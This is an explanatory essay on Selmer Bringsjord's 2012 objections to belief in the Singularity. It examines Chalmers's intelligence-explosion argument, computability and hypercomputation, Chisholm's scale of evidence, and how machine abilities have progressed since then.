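# Selmer Bringsjord's objections to belief in the Singularity

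## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion that Bringsjord attacks?

The Singularity is the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than humans. People who expect it usually reason that machines able to design machines will design better ones, which will design better ones still, and that machines will soon far surpass humans as a result. In 2012 the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord published two papers against this view. In one, he and two co-authors contend that believers in the Singularity lack adequate arguments or evidence. In the other, he uses the theory of computation to attack the most careful version of the reasoning, which the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010.

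Bringsjord teaches computer science and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he directs the AI and Reasoning Laboratory. He came to the field from philosophy, having written his doctoral thesis, *The Failure of Computationalism* (1987), at Brown University under Roderick Chisholm, whose scale for grading the strength of evidence he later applied to the Singularity. He takes a "logicist" approach to AI, which tries to produce intelligent behavior through formal logic. A logicist program stores information as formulas and derives conclusions from them step by step, using stated rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Bringsjord co-wrote, traces this tradition to Aristotle's theory of the syllogism.

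*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, appeared in the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed by two critical commentaries. One is by Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and the other is by Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the idea. Springer dates the volume 2012, but the laboratory's own publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) puts the chapter under 2013. An abstract by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord appeared on the book's website in July 2011, before Bello, of the US Office of Naval Research, joined them.

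"Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", which Selmer Bringsjord wrote alone, is part of a symposium on Chalmers's article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012), its guest editor, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the idea after a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The commentaries filled two issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 commentaries and about seven wholehearted skeptics. He thought only three of those skeptics, including Bringsjord, engaged his arguments in detail.

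### From Good to Chalmers

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

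The argument as it stands has a gap, because a machine that designs better than we do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) by supposing that humans built the first such machine. That machine is then no better than the best machine humans can design, and since it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors shorten the time needed to design the next processors. For him, a machine that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent.

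He then fixes three levels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. With these labels the argument runs:

- **(P1)** Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
- **(P2)** If there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will arrive soon after.
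- **(P3)** If there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will arrive soon after.
- **Conclusion:** Absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

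Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, or a decision to ban the research. If the term covered whatever might prevent a Singularity, the conclusion would be little more than the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. But on Chalmers's definition the systems must already have the capacity, so a proof that machines of some kind *cannot* create better ones would not be a defeater. It would show that a premise is false. Bringsjord looks for this sort of proof in his second paper.

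Chalmers defends (P1) mainly by appealing to brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact according to laws, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would behave roughly as a human does. The emulation would count as AI because he stipulates that intelligence, for this argument, depends only on behavior, so the argument doesn't require settling whether the emulation is conscious.

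Chalmers anticipates an objection from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no computer can emulate human thought because the brain uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers answers that even if Penrose is right, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. The argument does not require an AI to be a computer.

His other argument for (P1) is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument has held up less well. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in the symposium that any observers will find that intelligence evolved where they live, however rarely that happens in the universe, so our own case is poor evidence that it happens easily. Chalmers had little to add to their discussion. He still thought the evolutionary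 argument worth taking seriously, but he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

The case for (P2) depends on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, so if one of them yields AI, a better version should soon yield AI+. But brain emulation, the main support for (P1), is not clearly extendible, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is not more intelligent. Chalmers replies that researchers could study emulated brains, modify them or run them in large clusters, and would soon find an extendible method that way. He may be right, but this is a forecast about research and does not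 follow from the success of emulation.

He argues for (P3) by putting Good's reasoning in mathematical form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. Suppose each AIₙ creates a system AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ. Then after *n* further steps intelligence has risen by at least *n*δ, which is enough for AI++ if *n* is large enough. One can also treat δ as a ratio, in which case a gain of 10 percent per generation multiplies intelligence more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

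To show that every system can take the next step, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that the thesis might fail because intelligence has a ceiling, correlates poorly with skill at design, or brings diminishing returns. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Gains on that pattern never total more than about 21 percent. Chalmers responds that the thesis needs to hold only for one suitable class of systems and over a limited number of steps, say a hundred. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, still judges such growth assumptions undersupported. The thesis looks like the most vulnerable point in the argument, and it is a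 little surprising that the fideism chapter doesn't mention diminishing returns.

### The argument as Bringsjord and his co-authors restate it

Bringsjord and colleagues keep the three steps and change the wording. With HI for human intelligence, their version comes to this:

- **(P1)** There will be AI, and HI will create it.
- **(P2)** If there is AI, there will be AI+, and AI will create it.
- **(P3)** If there is AI+, there will be AI++, and AI+ will create it.
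- **Conclusion:** There will be AI++; that is, S will occur.

S is their label for the claim that the Singularity will happen in the near future, by which they mean in less than a century. (They also present Good's passage as support for (P2). Chalmers uses it for the step from AI+ to AI++, which was the second premise in a shorter version of his argument and is the third in this one. The slip does no harm.)

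The restated premises omit the defeater clause, which makes the believer's task harder. Chalmers has to show only what intelligent systems would do if nothing stopped them, and he says that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude a war or a ban. A defender of the restated premises has to rule out such events, or at least show that they are unlikely. Someone who gives the conditional claim a 60 percent chance and the absence of defeaters a 70 percent chance would give the unconditional claim a 42 percent chance (0.6 × 0.7). This person would accept Chalmers's conclusion as more likely than not but reject the unconditional one.

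The restated premises also drop the time clauses, which makes them easier to defend, since "there will be AI" is a weaker claim than "there will be AI within centuries". But the conclusion, S, still has a deadline, now less than a century. Bringsjord and colleagues call the restated argument formally valid, and it is valid as an argument for "there will be AI++". It does not establish S, because a deadline cannot be derived from premises that contain no dates, a problem they do not mention. To repair the argument, a reader has to put the deadline back into the premises. All three steps must then fit into less than a century, whereas Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step alone.

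They regard a century as "hyper-charitable", and it is, compared with most of the forecasts they list. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a Singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. They reject Chalmers's "centuries" because a span that long would no longer count as the foreseeable future. Their choice of target is fair for Kurzweil but fits Chalmers badly, since one can accept every premise of his 2010 argument without believing S.

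Naming the creator at each step also adds to what a believer must show. In Chalmers's case for (P2), "we" extend the method. If human engineers improved the learning algorithm behind an AI and so produced AI+, that would support his premise but not the restated one, which requires the AI to do the creating. Bringsjord has a reason for adding this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies the creation of one class of machine by another as the key process in the argument, and objects that neither Good nor Chalmers describes it rigorously. Once the premises concern what one class of machine can create, theorems about classes of machines may be relevant to them.

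### Turing machines, and machines beyond them

Those theorems belong to computability theory, which studies what different kinds of machine can compute. The theory is built on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that Turing described in 1936. The machine has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine should write, which way it should move and which state it should enter next, based on its current state and the symbol under the head. For instance, to add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine moves its head right past the strokes, writes another stroke in the first blank cell and halts. Any program on an ordinary computer can be broken down into steps of this kind. A faster computer finishes the steps sooner, but it can't compute any function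 that a Turing machine can't.

Some functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose a machine H always answered this correctly. One could then build a second machine, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D halts. Now suppose D receives its own text. If D halts, H had answered that it would not, and if D runs forever, H had answered that it would halt. H is wrong either way, so no such machine can exist. The question is easy to answer for many particular programs, but no single machine can answer it correctly for all of them.

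The Church–Turing thesis connects this mathematics with the everyday idea of calculation. It states that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could work out by following a fixed step-by-step procedure, given unlimited time and paper. Nearly all logicians accept the thesis, though nobody can strictly prove it, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. The thesis does not settle whether everything a human mind does consists in following such procedures, and the two sides of the dispute disagree about this. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue the "no" side, contrasts the halting problem, for which everyone accepts the proof of non-computability, with human cognition, for which no such proof is generally accepted.

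Hypercomputation is information processing that computes functions no Turing machine can compute. The relevant example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis studied in a 2000 paper. It works like an ordinary Turing machine, except that after infinitely many steps it enters a "limit" stage and then continues computing. At the limit stage, every cell whose symbol has settled keeps that symbol, and the head returns to the start of the tape. Such a machine can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. It writes 0 in a spare cell, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. At the limit stage it reads the cell, where 1 means that the program halted and 0 means that it never does.

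An infinite-time Turing machine is a mathematical definition, and nobody has built one. In the fideism chapter, it serves as a model of what a human mind might be, if minds can do what no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord also published a book on hypercomputation with Michael Zenzen in 2003, *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More*, and RAIR Lab lists a further defense of the idea, "The Myth of 'The Myth of Hypercomputation'", among his 2012 papers.

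## Why do Bringsjord and his co-authors call belief in the Singularity a matter of faith?

Philosophers of religion have long asked what could justify belief in a miracle such as the Resurrection. Bringsjord and his colleagues borrow this method to ask what could justify belief in S, the claim that the Singularity will happen within a century. They describe three standards that such a belief might meet, argue that belief in S fails two of them, and conclude that it can only be a matter of faith.

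### Events that resemble miracles

The comparison depends on a class of events that Bringsjord and his co-authors call "wutr", for weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would considerably change their beliefs and behavior if they learned it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet observe, and temporally removed if it is not in the recent past or the immediate future.

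Bringsjord and his co-authors explain what they mean by a matter of faith mostly through examples. They cite the Letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as confidence in things that people hope for and cannot see. Another example is the major miracles of the Christian creeds, which Leibniz wrote about. These were momentous if they happened, but later generations could not witness them. A tiny breach of physical law in a lifeless part of the universe would hardly count as a miracle, because nothing would depend on it. Belief in the Singularity fits easily, because nobody in 2012 had seen a machine vastly more intelligent than humans, and people who expect one do change their plans. They mention Chalmers's thinking about how to prepare as a level-headed example.

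Bringsjord and his co-authors are objecting to the believers' grounds for expecting the Singularity. They argue that the claim that it will happen has the same structure as the miracle claims, but they don't say that it is supernatural or that it won't happen. Bringsjord conceded in a 1992 book that machines will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, though he gave no date. Superintelligence could arrive next year without refuting their accusation, just as a winning lottery ticket does not show that the buyer had good reason to expect a win.

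### Chisholm's scale and the three standards

To grade evidence the authors use Chisholm's scale, which has nine points and runs from "certainly false" to "certain". At the midpoint a claim is counterbalanced, and a rational person would bet neither for it nor against it. Four levels lie above the midpoint:

| Level | How the authors illustrate it |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist"; "It seems to me that I'm sad" |
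| Evident | There is a cup in front of you, which you see while healthy and sober |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Roughly what an American court requires for a murder conviction |
| Probable | Better supported than its denial, but too weak for that conviction |

A report of one's own mood ranks above a claim about the cup because Chisholm was a foundationalist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he held that our knowledge of the world rests on certainties about how things appear to us.

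The levels are defined by comparison rather than by numbers. *Strength Factors* (2017), a later formal treatment of Chisholm's definitions, counts a claim as beyond reasonable doubt for a person when believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgment. The claim is certain if, in addition, no other claim is more reasonable for that person to believe.

The authors use this scale to define three views about belief in a wutr claim. Rationalists require a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricists require direct sense perception of the being or event, perhaps extended by a valid deduction. Fideists hold that one ought to believe the claim despite having little or no evidence for it, which the authors take to mean that every argument for the claim has at least one premise rated counterbalanced or lower.

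Strong rationalism requires premises that are certain, moderate rationalism requires premises that are evident, and weak rationalism requires premises that are probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors say they are strong rationalists. To readers who doubt that any premise is certain enough, they offer 1 = 1 and whatever follows from it. But no prediction follows from 1 = 1 or from facts about one's present state of mind, so a strong rationalist can't believe that any weighty event will happen in the distant future, however good the evidence.

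Vinge objects to this in his commentary, writing that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics". He says scientists combine reasoning with observations and experiments that they design to disprove as much as possible, as quickly as possible. He admits that people can rarely do this with future technology. In those cases, planners work with several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. His objection is good against strong rationalism but doesn't affect the weak form. It also does little to support belief in the Singularity, because one can plan for a scenario without believing that it will happen. Vinge even accepts that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic". He thinks entrepreneurs without any such faith would fail less often, but we would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations.

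The empiricist standard is looser than its definition suggests, at least for the past. Bringsjord and his co-authors count Gary Habermas's case for the Resurrection as empiricist, although nobody alive perceived that event, so they must accept the reports of earlier witnesses. Nobody has witnessed the future, so no forecast of a distant event could meet even this looser standard.

### An earthquake forecast as a test

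The authors' own list of temporally removed events includes a major earthquake that drops a vast part of California into the Pacific. That will not happen. As the US Geological Survey explains in *Will California eventually fall into the ocean?*, the two plates under the state are sliding past each other horizontally, at about 46 millimeters a year. An ordinary destructive earthquake makes a better test. It is weighty, nobody has seen it yet, and it may be decades away. (It involves no unseen "beings", but the authors speak of a "being or event" when they define empiricism, so this shouldn't matter.)

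The US Geological Survey (USGS) now gives a 74 percent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years, according to ABC News's *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (2026). USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) put the chance at 72 percent, based on recent earthquakes, better maps of active faults and a new probability model. Such figures depend heavily on the model. In USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015), the estimated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake somewhere in the state within 30 years rose from about 4.7 to about 7 percent because the modelers had begun to allow for ruptures that spread across several faults.

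The Bay Area earthquake forecast fails the empiricist standard, since nobody can perceive an earthquake that hasn't happened. It also fails strong and moderate rationalism, since a model of this kind is neither certain nor evident. It can pass weak rationalism if someone writes it out as a deduction: the faults are in a certain condition; if they are in that condition, a major earthquake will strike within 30 years; therefore one will. The argument is valid, and its conditional premise is probable, at about 74 percent.

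However, all the evidence that makes that premise probable is inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) illustrates induction with a person who sees a thousand white swans and infers that all swans are white. The observations make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Bringsjord and his co-authors allow such evidence, but only as support for a premise, and they don't explain how observations make a premise probable, which is the hard part of a forecast.

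A strong rationalist could sensibly answer that nobody should believe the earthquake will happen, only that it has a 74 percent chance. But someone who expects the Singularity can also give a probability, as Chalmers did when he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. The inductive evidence for the earthquake forecast is still much better, because seismologists can count past earthquakes, while no Singularity has ever occurred. The three standards don't measure this difference in the quality of evidence.

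### The elimination argument and the word "fideist"

"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" relies mainly on a disjunctive syllogism, which reaches a conclusion by excluding the alternatives. It holds that belief in a claim about something weighty, unseen and temporally removed ("wutr") is rationalist, empiricist or fideist, meaning based on faith. It argues that belief in the Singularity is neither rationalist nor empiricist, and concludes that it is fideist.

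The argument's form is valid, but the authors support its second premise mainly by examining one argument, the chain from (P1) to (P3). By their own definition, no argument for a fideist's claim has premises that are all better than counterbalanced, so finding fault with one argument is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Bringsjord co-wrote lists a second main argument for S, which Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based on the growth of computing speed. The chapter rejects it briefly, on Chalmers's ground that speed alone is not intelligence. That is probably fair to the crude version, but the authors would also need to rule out any other serious argument.

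A reader of the 2011 abstract raised a different objection in an online forum thread, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. The commenter wrote that a fideist thinks he has no evidence and needs none, while most people who expect the Singularity think they need evidence and have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong".

In their abstract, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord defined fideism as the view that one ought to believe despite having no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. This definition was open to the objection that hardly anyone who argues for S holds such a view. The chapter changed "no evidence" to "little or no evidence" and added the gloss about weak premises. Bringsjord and his co-authors can now classify people by the actual strength of their arguments, whatever those people think of the arguments themselves.

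This rescues the syllogism, but it makes anyone who defends a weighty forecast with a bad argument a fideist. Turing would be one. He predicted that by 2000 machines would match humans in conversation, and Bringsjord and his co-authors accuse him of the same "fatal sin" as the Singularity's believers. But Turing thought he had reasons, whereas Kierkegaard, their standard example of a fideist, knowingly recommended belief in the absurd. The forum commenter is right that calling both men fideists hides the difference between arguing badly and refusing to argue. That leaves the accusation that the evidence for S is poor, which is serious and has to be checked premise by premise.

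### Is (P1) certain, or beyond reasonable doubt?

Bringsjord and his co-authors start with (P1), the premise that humans will create AI. They ask the reader to suppose that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines, and are perhaps infinite-time Turing machines, while AI and the process of creating it are at the ordinary Turing level. They say it is then easy to prove that AI will never reach the human level, and they leave the proof as an exercise.

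If human minds are infinite-time Turing machines, they can compute some function that no Turing machine can compute, such as the one that solves the halting problem. An AI at the Turing level cannot compute that function. If equaling a human means computing whatever humans can compute, no such AI equals a human, and (P1) is false. The argument does not depend on the supposition about the process of creation, since a Turing-level machine has the same limits however its makers created it.

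These suppositions do not contradict one another, so the denial of (P1) is consistent. (P1) is therefore not a theorem of logic or of standard set theory, and the authors infer that it is not certain. The inference has a small gap, because they count "I exist" as certain even though it is not a theorem of set theory either. But (P1) is obviously not a truth of that sort, so the conclusion stands. It is a very weak conclusion, since one can also consistently deny that the sun will rise tomorrow.

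The next step is much less secure. Bringsjord and his co-authors say that the same reasoning "suffices" to show that (P1) is not beyond reasonable doubt, and they call the point "water-tight". But a supposition can be consistent without being grounds for reasonable doubt. A juror can consistently suppose that the defendant has an unknown identical twin who committed the murder, and may still convict. In Chisholm's terms, the authors have to show that believing (P1) is no more reasonable than withholding judgment. For that, their whole supposition must have enough in its favor to make a sensible person hesitate.

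Bringsjord and his co-authors also say it is not beyond reasonable doubt that people who place the human mind above the Turing level are wrong, and they cite Bringsjord's earlier work in support. Even if this is granted, the supposition also requires that AI stay at the Turing level. As Chalmers answered Penrose, if brains do something that no Turing machine can do, engineers might build artificial systems that do it too. In that case (P1) is still true, even though human minds exceed Turing machines. Bringsjord can reply that such systems would not be AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does define the field as limited to machines at the Turing level. But that definition would only change what the systems are called. Still, nobody has built a hypercomputer, so anyone who takes seriously the idea that minds exceed the Turing level has some reason to doubt that engineers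 could copy them within a century. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about minds.

The authors also extend the conclusion to (P2) and (P3), which seems to be a plain mistake. Both premises are conditionals, and in first-order logic, which the authors assume their readers can use, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. In the imagined case, AI never arrives, so "if there is AI, there will be AI+" and "if there is AI+, there will be AI++" are both true, and the case gives no reason to doubt them. The authors needed a case in which AI arrives but fails to create anything better.

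Anissimov finds no basis for the claim about human minds. He thinks that Occam's razor and decades of cognitive science support treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He suspects that "human exceptionalism" is behind the claim, and compares it with the old beliefs that an immaterial soul moves the body and that humans stand apart from the animals. He also argues that ordinary computers can compute intelligence, because cognitive scientists broadly agree that intelligence is a collection of fuzzy algorithms and, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that an algorithm can.

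This objection doesn't defeat the argument about certainty, because Bringsjord and his co-authors only suppose there that minds exceed Turing machines. It does bear on their argument about reasonable doubt, which needs that supposition to be credible.

In his encyclopedia entry, Bringsjord answers a similar argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett by pointing out that the Church-Turing thesis covers only step-by-step procedures, not information processing that goes beyond them. Jack Copeland agrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, and adds that whether physics permits a machine that does more is still an open empirical question. Copeland also coined the term that gives the blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy* its title. It refers to the error of deriving a computational theory of mind from the thesis.

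Anissimov does not quite commit this fallacy, because he separately assumes that intelligence consists of algorithms. His conclusion follows from that assumption, but Bringsjord denies that assumption, so the thesis does not advance the dispute, and both sides have to return to the evidence about minds. Copeland's open question helps Bringsjord only modestly there, since physics might permit hypercomputation even if no brain performs it.

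### If the premises are only probable

The believer can still adopt weak rationalism and say that each premise is merely probable. Bringsjord and his co-authors say they have not seen such humility among people who proclaim that superintelligent machines are coming, though they have seen it in philosophy of religion, where Richard Swinburne argues only that God's existence is more probable than not.

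This standard is easy to meet. Suppose someone thinks that AI will arrive with probability 0.7, that AI+ will follow if it does with probability 0.7, and that AI++ will follow AI+ with probability 0.7. (The numbers are only an illustration, since Chisholm's levels aren't numerical.) Each premise is probable, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. Unless AI++ could arrive by some other route, this person ought to think that it probably won't arrive. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 0.79 for the whole sequence to have even odds.

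The multiplication uses the probability of each step given that the one before it has happened. If 0.7 is instead the probability that each premise is true, and (P2) and (P3) are read as conditionals of first-order logic, deduction guarantees only a much lower probability for the conclusion. Adams and Levine state the theorem that the probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. That sum is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.1.

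The conclusion's probability can be as low as 0.1 even when each premise has a probability of 0.7. This happens if there are ten equally likely futures: three in which AI never arrives, three in which AI arrives but AI+ does not, three in which AI+ arrives but AI++ does not, and one in which AI++ arrives. (P1) is false only in the first three, (P2) only in the next three, and (P3) only in the three after that. Each premise is therefore true in seven of the ten futures, while the conclusion is true in one.

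Bringsjord and his co-authors use a "weakest-link principle", on which an argument is only as strong as its weakest inferential link. Grading the conclusion by its weakest premise in the same way gives it 0.7 in both examples, which is far too generous to the believer. They therefore had a better objection to weak rationalism than any they made, namely that a person can satisfy weak rationalism and still have no good reason to believe S.

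Bringsjord and his co-authors do not make this calculation. They argue that none of the premises is probable even on its own, citing what machines could do in 2012 and the lack of any account of what superhuman intelligence would be.

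## Do the abilities of actual machines make the argument's premises probable?

In 2012 Bringsjord and colleagues gave two examples of what machines could not do. One was conversation, in which they said a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine. The other was automatic programming, in which a machine receives a mathematical specification of a function and writes a program that computes it. They said no machine could do this even for functions from introductory programming classes. In their view, anyone looking for perceptible signs of human-level AI would find "paralysis" where there should have been steady advance.

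From this they argued that the premises were not even probable. If AI began with Aristotle's logic, people had worked on it for more than two thousand years. Hardware had become so fast that the brain seemed as slow as "a disoriented caterpillar", yet machines still programmed worse than a mediocre novice. They therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that humans would create AI and saw no reason to think that AI would create AI+, though they conceded that this wasn't much of an argument.

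### The two tests since 2012

Vinge doubted the programming example in his commentary. He called it an interesting milestone, asked to hear more about it, and guessed that the computers of 2012 could already compete with people at the task.

He was probably right, at least about the test as worded. The equations f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = (n + 1) × f(n) specify the factorial, a typical beginner's function, and compilers for functional programming languages had been turning such equations into running programs for decades. Other specifications only state a condition, for example that f(n) is the largest whole number whose square is at most n. But if a machine can check the condition, and exactly one number meets it, a generic program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds that number. This may be very slow, but the test required only a program that computes f.

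The test as written also covers an "arbitrary" function on the natural numbers, and no ordinary computer will ever pass that version. Some functions, such as the one that solves the halting problem, have a clear specification but no program. Limiting the test to computable functions does not help. Take any program p, and let f(n) be 1 for every n if p halts and 0 for every n if it does not. Either way f is constant, so it is computed by a program that always prints 1 or one that always prints 0. But a machine that always picked the right program would have solved the halting problem. People can't do this reliably either. If p searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, picking the right program means settling the conjecture. A fair test has to use functions that people know how to program.

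Machines are now far past the beginner's level at work of that kind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which is skeptical about the Singularity, describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. Revising such software is much harder than writing a program for the factorial, though this is not quite the 2012 test because the system starts from existing code.

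Machines have also overtaken the toddler, at least in writing. Toddlers can't write essays, whereas *Language and Thought* (2025) credits large language models with "reasonably intelligent conversation" and with original essays on almost any topic. It also points out that both Descartes and Turing treated such skill with language as a critical mark of reasoning. People still disagree about whether these models have passed the Turing test. Rapaport (2026) sorts out the positions and argues that whether we take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". The chapter's comparison with a toddler, however, was much less demanding than Turing's test.

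Bringsjord made more specific claims in an interview posted in December 2022, Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*. He denied that a machine could turn one sentence into a coherent 500-word story without plagiarizing. He also gave machines "no chance" of solving a new word problem: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number? (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) Ordinary chatbots now do both. Bringsjord also said that AI had never joined mathematicians in making meaningful contributions. Since then, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price has used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about primitive sets of numbers. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it.

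His other objection does not depend on what machines can do. In an August 2025 summary from Mind Matters News, he grants that chatbots produce convincing outputs but denies that they understand the concepts they manipulate. In *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism* (2025), a podcast from the same outlet, he argues that neither numbers nor the people who think about them are physical. He may be right about both, but neither point counts against (P1) as Chalmers means it, because Chalmers defines AI by its behavior.

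### How probable is (P1) now?

Bringsjord and colleagues treated the failures of 2012 as evidence against (P1), so they should accept the steady progress since then as evidence for it. Their appeal to two thousand years of failure was weak even in 2012, because nobody had a computer for nearly all of that time.

But a toddler and a mediocre novice are easy to beat, and Chalmers's AI must match an average adult. In early 2026, philosophers were arguing about whether language models had already matched one. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) complained that an article on the question had in effect defined human intelligence as the ability to do many different tasks that used to need a human. The commenter thought this definition served the article's purpose but was not philosophically useful.

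Progress may also be uneven. Nautilus reports on a new test that suggests some newer language models are less smart than older ones, though this would not mean a return to the paralysis of 2012.

The restated premise (P1) is only that humans will create AI at some point. Machines can now converse, write programs and help solve open problems in mathematics, so it is much more reasonable to believe (P1) than to disbelieve it. This makes (P1) at least "probable" on Chisholm's scale.

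### Must believers know what superhuman intelligence consists in?

Bringsjord and colleagues had a second argument, which they considered more principled and which a chatbot's good performance cannot refute. Let L(M) be the level of intelligence of a machine M, and count humans as machines for the sake of argument. The three premises imply that L(HI) < L(AI+). Someone who holds that the premises are probable therefore claims to know that machines above the human level will probably arrive. They argue that this person must then know how the two levels differ. They searched the writings of believers for an explanation and came up "utterly empty".

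They also require the account to describe a difference between the functions that humans can compute and the functions that AI+ can compute. Greater speed does not count, as they illustrate with chess. An algorithm for perfect chess has existed for a long time. It works backward from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Chess has far too many positions for any existing computer to finish the job. They argue that if aliens landed with hardware fast enough to do it, we wouldn't be very impressed, and we wouldn't call their machines ultraintelligent.

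That is probably true of the chess players, but perhaps only because chess is such a narrow skill. An equally trivial program could do mathematics by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof of a given statement. If a proof or disproof exists, aliens who could run this program fast enough might find it in an afternoon, even for questions that had defeated mathematicians for centuries. Most people would be impressed by that, even though the aliens' only advantage would be speed.

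In the interview, Bringsjord extends the point to Go. He says a perfect strategy for the game exists, so programs such as AlphaGo, which beat human champions, are only following algorithms "slavishly". But an exhaustive procedure can exist without a machine using it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, within a learning framework that humans had designed.

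In the same interview, Bringsjord calls predictions based on computing speed a "hardware fetish". Nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly, he says, and Picasso's speed does not make him a better painter than Rembrandt. Vinge had already answered a similar point in his commentary. He agreed that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman by running faster, but thought the right comparison was a program that could pass a demanding Turing test, run much faster. He calls the result "weak superhumanity" because he expects real superhuman intelligence to involve much more.

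At a thousand times human speed, such a mind would complete a 40-year career in about 15 days. Bringsjord's remark about Picasso is fair for a single painting, but Good's argument concerns what machines can design. An engineer with that much extra time could design a great deal. Vinge's example shows that believers can describe a kind of superhuman machine about as precisely as Turing described his test. But it doesn't establish (P2), because Chalmers agrees with Bringsjord that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence.

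If time is unlimited, the demand for a difference in computable functions rules out superhuman intelligence in ordinary computers by definition. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any step-by-step procedure, so no ordinary computer can compute a function that this person can't. Chalmers would object that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If time is limited, speed matters after all, because it affects what can be computed in the time available.

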